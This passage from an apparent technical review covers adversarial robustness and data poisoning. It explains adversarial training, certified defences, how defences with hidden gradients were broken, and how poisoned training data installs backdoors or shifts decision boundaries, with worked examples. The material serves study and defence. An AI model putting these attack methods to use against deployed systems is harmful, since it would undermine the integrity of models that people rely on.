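| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
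| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for house numbers and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the budget, and the distances from test images to training images were even larger.

If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. Such a change leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual limit on the size of a change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

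Their measurements are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the proof requires every possible image to be separated, and they could measure only the images in the datasets. Samples in high dimensions tend to be far apart. Two examples from the imaginary task above would almost certainly differ by much more than 0.12, twice the attacker's budget, in at least one of their 10,000 weak features. Data from that task would therefore pass the same test, even though the trade-off is proven there.

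Human vision is a better argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people usually classify these images correctly and small perturbations don't affect their answers. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier could be as accurate as people and still be less accurate than an ordinary network.

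Yang and colleagues also showed that at least part of the observed loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. On images of house numbers, they added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to a variant of adversarial training. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Both couldn't have risen together if the original network had already reached an inherent limit. In practice, however, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the robust models still had lower clean accuracy on average on every benchmark.

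### How much data robustness requires

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form round clouds of points centred on opposite sides of the origin. When each point has d coordinates and a suitable amount of noise, a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy under an l-infinity budget ε, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

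A few examples give only a weak estimate of where the centres lie. The estimate is good enough when a classifier adds up all the inputs, but it is so small in each input that it fits within the attacker's budget. The attacker can subtract it from one class and add it to the other. The two classes then look identical given what the learner knows, so the learner can do no better than guess.

The result depends heavily on how the data are distributed. If every input value is either +1 or −1, rounding to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. Handwritten digits nearly fit this two-value pattern, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on them but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

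Prach and Lampert constructed a much worse case. Each input contains a string of +1s and −1s that determines the label through an arbitrary rule, plus one tiny feature that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. But an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier must learn the rule, which has no pattern and amounts to a table with one entry for every possible string. For strings of length 22, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A learner with 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, would average less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

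Real images are a less extreme case, but experiments show a similar pattern. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose design guarantees that small input changes cause only small output changes, which let them prove a minimum robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training data raised that minimum by about 5 percentage points. The networks could fit the training images robustly, so they were limited by their performance on new images.

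The extra data doesn't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a robust classifier's error into two parts: how often its predictions are wrong, and how often they change under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, and the researchers improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with unlabelled images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) recounts a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one.

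### How many parameters robustness requires

Size may be another constraint. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of l-2 change in its input. For a model with m parameters that fits n training examples with d inputs each, they proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

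L ≥ √(n × d / m)

Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters. Keeping the model's Lipschitz constant L small, so that a small change to the input can't change the output much, takes about n × d parameters, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or roughly 154 million. A model with a hundredth as many parameters would have a Lipschitz constant at least ten times larger.

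The proof is a counting argument. On the data it covers, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with m parameters can represent roughly e^m distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if m is at least about nd/L².

This argument needs three assumptions. The first is that the labels contain some noise and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise allows, so the conclusion may not hold if training stops early. The second is that the parameters are not extremely large. The third is that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on them. This property holds for bell-shaped distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody has shown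 that it holds for photographs.

Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless applied the law to real data, which they called highly speculative. In place of the number of pixels, they used a guess at how many independent ways the images vary, which is a much smaller number. They predicted that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters for handwritten digits. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had risen sharply at around 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

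Later work shows how much the law depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the assumption, but its bound loses the factor d. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, kept the full bound for data with more extreme values, but only when the model's complexity, roughly its number of parameters, is at most 61 times the number of examples. On CIFAR-10, the original law requires 3,072 parameters per example, well outside that range. There, Peter's weaker bound shows only that a model needs at least about n × √d parameters, or 2.8 million.

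A large network isn't necessarily robust. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which one family of models was not robust at any size, while another became robust once it had about n × d parameters.

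## Training against perturbations and how far it has worked

None of the results above shows how to build a robust classifier. The method that has worked best is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with one-step attacks in 2014, and Madry and colleagues gave it its current form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Adversarial training looks for weights that still have a low loss after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget to every training input. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the problem as

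min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the search that an evasion attack performs. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

### One training step

The algorithm alternates between the two problems. It holds the weights fixed and attacks every example in a batch, usually with projected gradient descent. Then it holds the attacked inputs fixed and updates the weights.

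The lender's model is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose it multiplies income, debt, years in the job and missed payments by the weights 2, −2, 1 and −3, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability of repayment with the logistic function. An applicant who did repay has the values 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Her score is 0.5, which gives a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47. With a budget of 0.05 for each number, one step of adversarial training goes as follows:

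1. Attack the input. The worst change lowers income and years in the job by 0.05 and raises debt and missed payments by 0.05. The score falls to 0.1, the probability to 52%, and the loss rises to 0.64.
2. Compute the gradient at the attacked input. In this model, the slope for each weight is the probability minus 1, times the input value. The four slopes are −0.26, −0.17, −0.21 and −0.12.
3. Update the weights. A learning rate of 1 (far larger than usual, to make the change visible) gives new weights of 2.26, −1.83, 1.21 and −2.88.

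If the attacker now makes the worst change again, the probability only falls to 61%, compared with 52% before the update.

Over many applicants, adversarial training discourages the model from relying on non-robust features. The attack makes repayers look more like defaulters and vice versa, which reduces the average difference between the two groups by 0.10 on every input. If repayers' incomes are on average only 0.04 higher, the attacked repayers appear to earn less than the attacked defaulters. Income is then a non-robust feature, and training pushes its weight towards zero.

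The update can hold the attacked inputs fixed if the attack found the worst case, because the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the loss at the worst-case input. Projected gradient descent only gets close to the worst case, and training on a much weaker attack may achieve little. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers trained text classifiers against GCG, a gradient-guided search for text that flips the label, aiming to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%. When they trained on random text instead, no model of any size reached that goal.

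The search also makes training slow. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255 each, so every update requires eleven gradient computations instead of one. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed this on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. One pass through the data took 3 seconds with ordinary training and 30 seconds with adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 46.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 83.8%.

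Their network also resisted attacks much better on training images than on test images, with accuracy 25 percentage points higher under a 20-step attack. Robust accuracy on test images can even fall while the training loss is still improving, a problem known as robust overfitting.

### Separating mistakes from fragility

An input can fail a robustness test because the model misclassifies it anyway, or because the model classifies it correctly but an attack changes the answer. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Hongyang Zhang and colleagues gave each kind of failure a name:

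robust error = natural error + boundary error

A loan model with 90% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10%, a boundary error of 35%, and a robust error of 45%.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

loss = cross-entropy on the clean input + λ × KL(clean prediction ‖ attacked prediction)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the loan model gives a 90% chance of repayment on the clean form and 60% on the attacked one. The divergence is

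0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

If the attack reduces the probability only to 85%, the divergence is about 0.01. During training, TRADES searches for the change that makes the divergence largest.

The constant λ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. A higher value usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but the best setting depends on the network. Wu, Song and colleagues raised λ from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

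Much of TRADES's lead over the original network by Madry and colleagues probably comes from robust overfitting. On the RobustBench leaderboard, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.1% on CIFAR-10, against 44.0% for the original network. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that ordinary adversarial training does about as well as TRADES if it stops before the overfitting sets in, and their network (a wider one) has 53.4% on the same leaderboard. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with both methods, TRADES was ahead by less than 3 points.

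### Proving that no attack exists

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, since a better attack might still succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) offered a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, building on an earlier one derived from differential privacy. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the input, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

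Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p among the noisy copies, and every other label has a probability of at most q. No change with an l-2 size below R can then alter the result, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", then

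R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much for any classifier. In the worst case, the boundary between "cat" and the other labels is a flat surface at right angles to the change. The share of votes for "cat" after a change of size r is then Φ(1.28 − r/0.25), where Φ turns a position back into a probability. This share drops to one half at r = 0.32.

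This guarantee is weak against the usual l-infinity budget. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an l-2 size of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, certifying that distance requires the classifier to give the same label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies, which nobody can establish by sampling. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. More noise increases the radius for a given p but hides the object, which reduces accuracy.

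Smoothing also makes prediction slow, because each answer requires many runs of the classifier. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are often either slow in this way or less robust against actual attacks than the best adversarially trained networks. Other certificates come from analysing the network's computations directly. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network certified this way, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% and 32.6% measured under attack. Because these figures nearly match, its true robust accuracy is almost certain, but its clean accuracy is only 44.7%.

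### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences reported high robust accuracy without a proof, and most of the prominent ones failed when someone attacked them properly. Often the defence had made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The defence appears to work, even though a slightly larger change could still flip the label.

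Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and found ways around it. If a defence contains a step like rounding, the attacker runs the step normally but computes the gradient as if it had left its input unchanged. If the defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence runs a long optimisation that makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables. Of nine defences accepted at a major 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and these attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

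Some symptoms can reveal the problem without a new attack: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.

A poorly chosen attack loss can also make a network look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained on the most damaging of several random perturbations. Its accuracy was 41.8% under a 10-step attack that used cross-entropy, and 33.5% with 20 steps. A 20-step attack that used Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss reduced it to 0%.

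Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but this was often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 recently published defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input alter which signals are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the slope at any single point is useless to an attacker. The attackers instead estimated a usable slope from many nearby points, and cut the robust accuracy of one such network to 0.16%.

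### A standard attack and its limits

Adaptive attacks take expertise and are hard to compare across papers. In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly after all of them. Torp and colleagues list the components:

- An untargeted version of projected gradient descent that uses cross-entropy and sets its own step size.
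- A targeted version that uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change that works.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches and keeps whatever helps.

The logits ratio prevents one simple form of gradient hiding. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but it can make the network so confident that a computer rounds the slope of the cross-entropy to zero. The ratio divides one difference between logits by another, so the factor of 100 cancels. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can catch some other cases of gradient hiding.

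Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The corrections can be extreme. Four published defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard have a clean accuracy of about 90% but a robust accuracy below 2%.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop at prediction time. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and publishes the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 18.5% for k-Winners-Take-All, but giving two of its component attacks more random restarts lowered this to 7.4%.

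A recent correction affects the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. MeanSparse, which adds an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. An attack that replaces the operator's slope with a smoother one reduces the robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network MeanSparse was built on. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench also lowers MeanSparse's robust accuracy, from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the best model's 42.66%.

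The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard date from 2024. Wu and colleagues have since reported 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their network is a standard vision transformer with no added operator, so there is less reason to suspect masked gradients. Adaptive attacks could still lower the robust accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, so they don't show how much accuracy an ordinary model would have. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones, across four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget. The table gives averages, with differences in percentage points.

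| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference from best ordinary model | Difference from same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

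The difference from the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a better design and some learned from far more data. The last column is a fairer measure, although only 90 of the 186 robust models have an ordinary counterpart with exactly the same architecture and a published accuracy. The comparison is still imperfect because the accuracies come from different training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel used older versions of the ordinary models instead of improved ones, so the real loss there may be larger.

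The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity budget are on average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and the ten most robust ImageNet models are 13.1 points below. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The best ordinary model improved less, from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap shrank by almost half.

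Combining models can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS mixes the predictions of an ordinary network and a robust one. According to RobustBench, it has 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the most robust single network. The mixture gains about eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, which suggests that current single networks are still well short of any theoretical limit on having both. However, it requires running two large networks for every prediction.

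### What more data and larger networks achieve

Schmidt and colleagues predicted that robust classifiers would need more data, and the largest gains on CIFAR-10 have come from adding it. A diffusion model trained on the original 50,000 photographs generates most of the extra images. This kind of model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise step by step. The results in the table are from Huang and colleagues, except for the last row, which is from RobustBench. Each network's name gives its depth, then its width.

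| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The models trained on larger datasets also trained for longer, and those in the last two rows are larger networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. Wu and colleagues isolated it by changing only the mix of original and generated images in each training batch. Their vision transformer had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step attack when trained only on the original photographs, 73.6% when trained only on generated images, and 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated.

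It isn't obvious why generated images help so much when the generator learned from the same photographs as the classifier. The images reduce overfitting, and many researchers attribute the rest of the gain to their high quality. Huang and colleagues suggest that quality may not be the main reason, and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also trained the classifier to match the generator's internal features, which raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without any generated images.

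Larger networks and longer training also help. Wu and colleagues started with a vision transformer that had 71.3% robust accuracy. They gained about 0.9 points from using a larger version and 1.2 points from training three times as long. Their best result, 74.97%, came from training the larger version five times as long.

These gains are slowing. The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 22 points between the 2018 entry from Madry and colleagues and the best entry of 2020, but by only about 9 more points by 2025. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the network in the table's last row, studied this trend in 2024. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results as showing that robustness improves with data and network size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images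 also fool people. Later work led by Bartoldson describes scaling up existing methods as highly inefficient.

Scaling up has helped more on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, beating the previous record by 11.4 points. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then switched briefly to full-size images and a three-step attack. In a smaller test, shrinking the images cut the computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points. Bubeck and Sellke had speculated that a robust ImageNet network would need at least 10 billion parameters, ten times as many as this one has.

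For text classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that larger models need fewer attacked examples to become robust. On a spam detection task, the number needed was proportional to N^(−0.42), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about 62% fewer. But attacking and processing each example takes more compute with a larger model, which offsets some of the reduction.

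Does ordinary training on more data help too? Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their changes were plainly visible and had no size limit, and included coloured geometric patterns, pasted objects, blur and artistic styles. The average success rate of these attacks followed

success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

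Increasing the training data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images reduces the predicted rate only from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. But the models with more data also tended to be larger, and these figures don't separate the two effects. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. The attacks were not tailored to each model, so the results are weak evidence about worst-case robustness.

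### More computation at prediction time

Another way to use more computation is to let a model reason longer before it answers. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that this protected language models against many text attacks but helped much less with altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra computation helps mainly when the training data resembled the attacked data.

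The test used three related models that answer questions about images and had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. A white-box attacker changed the image to make each model give a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The defence was a sentence in the prompt that described the object correctly and told the model to trust the text over the image. Repeating the sentence was a crude way to use more computation. The table shows the average number of attack steps needed at a very large perturbation budget of 64/255.

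| Adversarial training | Sentence left out | Sentence repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained the most by far. When the researchers reduced the budget to 16/255, the lightly trained model also gained, from an average of 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, because a smaller change keeps the image closer to what the model saw in training.

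But the number of attack steps measures the attacker's effort, and an attacker can easily take 63 steps instead of 25. A separate test with 200 altered photographs measured accuracy directly. Written reasoning raised the heavily trained model's accuracy from 62% to 73%, and the lightly trained model's from 56% to 65.5%. The model without adversarial training improved from 38% to 44.5%, which was not statistically significant at the researchers' 1% threshold. The photographs came from attacks on other models, so they are an easier test than a white-box attack. More computation at prediction time therefore seems to add to the benefit of adversarial training, but there is little evidence that it can replace that training.

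### What tests with a fixed budget leave out

Robust accuracy doesn't measure how rare the changes that fool a model are. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random change. They argue that this is closer to what many applications need, since a system can be acceptable if its failure rate is low enough. Their benchmark covers 229 trained models, and they conclude that adversarial training usually provides probabilistic robustness as a by-product, often outperforming methods designed for it.

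However, their score includes only the images that a model classifies correctly without noise. This favours adversarially trained models, which make more mistakes on clean images. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that a model gets right under random noise. The table shows this share for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and expresses the largest change to each pixel as a fraction of the brightness range.

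| Training | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Correct with noise up to 0.03 | Correct with noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With random noise | 0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

When random noise is roughly the size of the standard perturbation budget, the ordinary model classifies more images correctly than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is better when the noise is four times larger. For faint sensor noise, ordinary training or low-compute training on random noise is therefore a better choice, but neither protects against an attacker.

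Robustness under one norm also doesn't guarantee robustness under another. Huang and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained only against l-infinity attacks. The larger network, which also had more data, had 70.7% robust accuracy under the l-infinity budget, against 67.3% for the smaller one. Under an l-2 budget of 0.5, the smaller network did slightly better, with 70.3% against 69.8%. A network that Wu and colleagues trained against l-2 attacks had 86.1% under the same l-2 budget. Average robust accuracy also hides differences between classes, some of which are much easier to attack than others.

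Training on visible changes has a similar limitation. Zimmerli and colleagues covered half of a network's training images with coloured geometric patterns. The network learned to cope with new arrangements of the shapes but not with new colours. Six people who classified images under one of the hardest patterns got more than 93% right at every level of opacity.

A budget can also be too large if it allows changes that alter what the image shows. In one experiment by McDonald and colleagues, the attacker tried to make a model describe a football as a cube. Against the heavily trained model, the attack succeeded only by redrawing the ball with flat sides and corners. A robustness test counts "cube" as an error, although a person might give the same answer for the altered image.

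## How poisoned training data changes a model

The victim of a poisoning attack trains on the attacker's records in the usual way and ends up with weights that serve the attacker.

### Three goals

Some attackers poison training data to lower a model's overall accuracy. Others want the model to misclassify one chosen input. For example, a loan applicant might want her own application approved. Attackers can also create a backdoor, which makes the model give the output they want whenever an input contains a certain pattern. A lender's model might learn to approve any application whose stated income ends in 137, which lets the attacker decide later whose applications get approved.

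| Goal | Does the attacker alter the test input? | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | No | Falls |
| Misclassify one chosen input | No | Almost none |
| Install a backdoor | Yes, by adding the trigger | Almost none |

A lender who measures clean accuracy can therefore notice the first kind of attack but will probably miss the other two. Attackers can also use poisoning for narrower aims, such as exposing private records or shifting errors onto one group of people.

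Attacks also differ in which part of a training example they change. Label flipping changes only the label, while a clean-label attack changes only the input, in a way that leaves the label looking correct to a person. Other attacks change both.

### Moving a boundary with ten points

Suppose a classifier has one input and two classes. Class A has 100 training points around 0, class B is centred on 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Training computes the mean of each class, and the classifier assigns each new input to the class with the nearer mean. The boundary is therefore at 2, and a member of class B is misclassified if it falls more than two standard deviations below its centre, which happens 2.3% of the time.

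An attacker now adds ten points at 20, all labelled A:

new mean of A = (100 × 0 + 10 × 20) / 110 ≈ 1.82

new boundary = (1.82 + 4) / 2 ≈ 2.91

A member of class B is now misclassified if it falls more than 1.09 standard deviations below the class's centre, so the error rate on class B rises to about 14%. The error rate on class A falls from 2.3% to 0.2%. If the classes are equally common, the overall error rate triples to 7%.

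The attacker could do more damage by putting the ten points at 45. Class A's mean would then be slightly higher than class B's, and the classifier would mislabel nearly all of class A and about half of class B.

With medians instead of means, the boundary barely moves. Ten extra points on the right shift the median of class A from 0 to about 0.13, which puts the boundary at 2.06 and the error rate on class B at 2.6%. Moving those ten points from 20 to 45 makes no difference. The attacker could move the median as far as they like only by adding about as many points as class A already has. Ordinary neural network training averages the gradients of many records, so it is more like the mean than the median.

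### A problem with two levels

The attacker in this example chooses points while knowing how training will respond to them. In general, let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned records and θ the model's weights. The attacker wants to

minimise over P: attacker's loss(θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on D and P together

The loss that the attacker minimizes depends on the goal. To make the model misclassify one chosen input, the attacker uses the loss on that input with the wrong label. For a backdoor, the attacker uses the average loss on inputs that contain the trigger, with the attacker's label. To lower overall accuracy, the attacker uses the negative of the ordinary loss.

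The inner problem is easy in the class-mean example. Moving one poison by 1 moves the mean of class A by 1/110 and the boundary by 1/220. A deep network has no such formula. An evasion attacker holds the weights fixed, so one pass forward and back through the network gives the gradient. But a poisoner needs to know how a pixel in a training image affects the weights after thousands of updates, each of which depends on the ones before. Computing this exactly means working backwards through the whole training run and repeating this after each adjustment to the poison. The poisoner also usually doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the training batches.

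In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues called direct optimisation intractable for deep networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) had approximated it by looking only a few training steps ahead, and was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the approximation still took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

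The direct approach has since become feasible for at least some small networks. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computed gradients through a short training run of 12 passes over CIFAR-10. Changing 2.5% of the training data reduced test accuracy by 14%, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it by less than 1%.

### Teaching a spam filter the wrong words

Spam filters were an early target because anyone can send them training data. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Stern, Mason and Shepherd showed in 2004 that adding common English words to spam made a filter less precise. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used a stronger version of this idea against SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. Before some smoothing, SpamBayes scores each word as

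score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. A score near 1 points to spam. Suppose the filter has 5,000 training messages of each kind, and the word "auditor" appears in 30 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Its score is 0.06. An attacker then sends 101 messages that contain "auditor" along with thousands of other ordinary words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the score rises to 0.77. Once this has happened to enough words, ordinary emails start to look like spam.

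The attack messages in the experiment contained 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups. When they made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. The attack messages were so long that their share of the text was much larger than their share of the messages. At 2% of messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the genuine email.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain and sends spam that includes them. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the target emails.

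### Crafted points and flipped labels

The spam attack needs no optimisation, because adding another word never weakens it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, addressed the two-level problem directly. A support vector machine's solution changes smoothly when one training point moves slightly, so they could calculate how each small move would affect the error rate.

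"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012) describes an attack on classifiers trained with 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. The attacker took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and altered the image by following the gradient that increased the classifier's error. In the example runs, adding this single image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Flipping the label without changing the image did much less damage. However, the attacker had to know the training data and control the label, and one image made up 1% of the small training set.

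Random label flips are a weak attack on many classifiers. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 digit images. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0% for logistic regression, a linear classifier, but only from 94.8% to 94.0% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With ten classes, random flips spread the wrong labels over nine alternatives, so the correct label remains by far the most common among similar images. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong.

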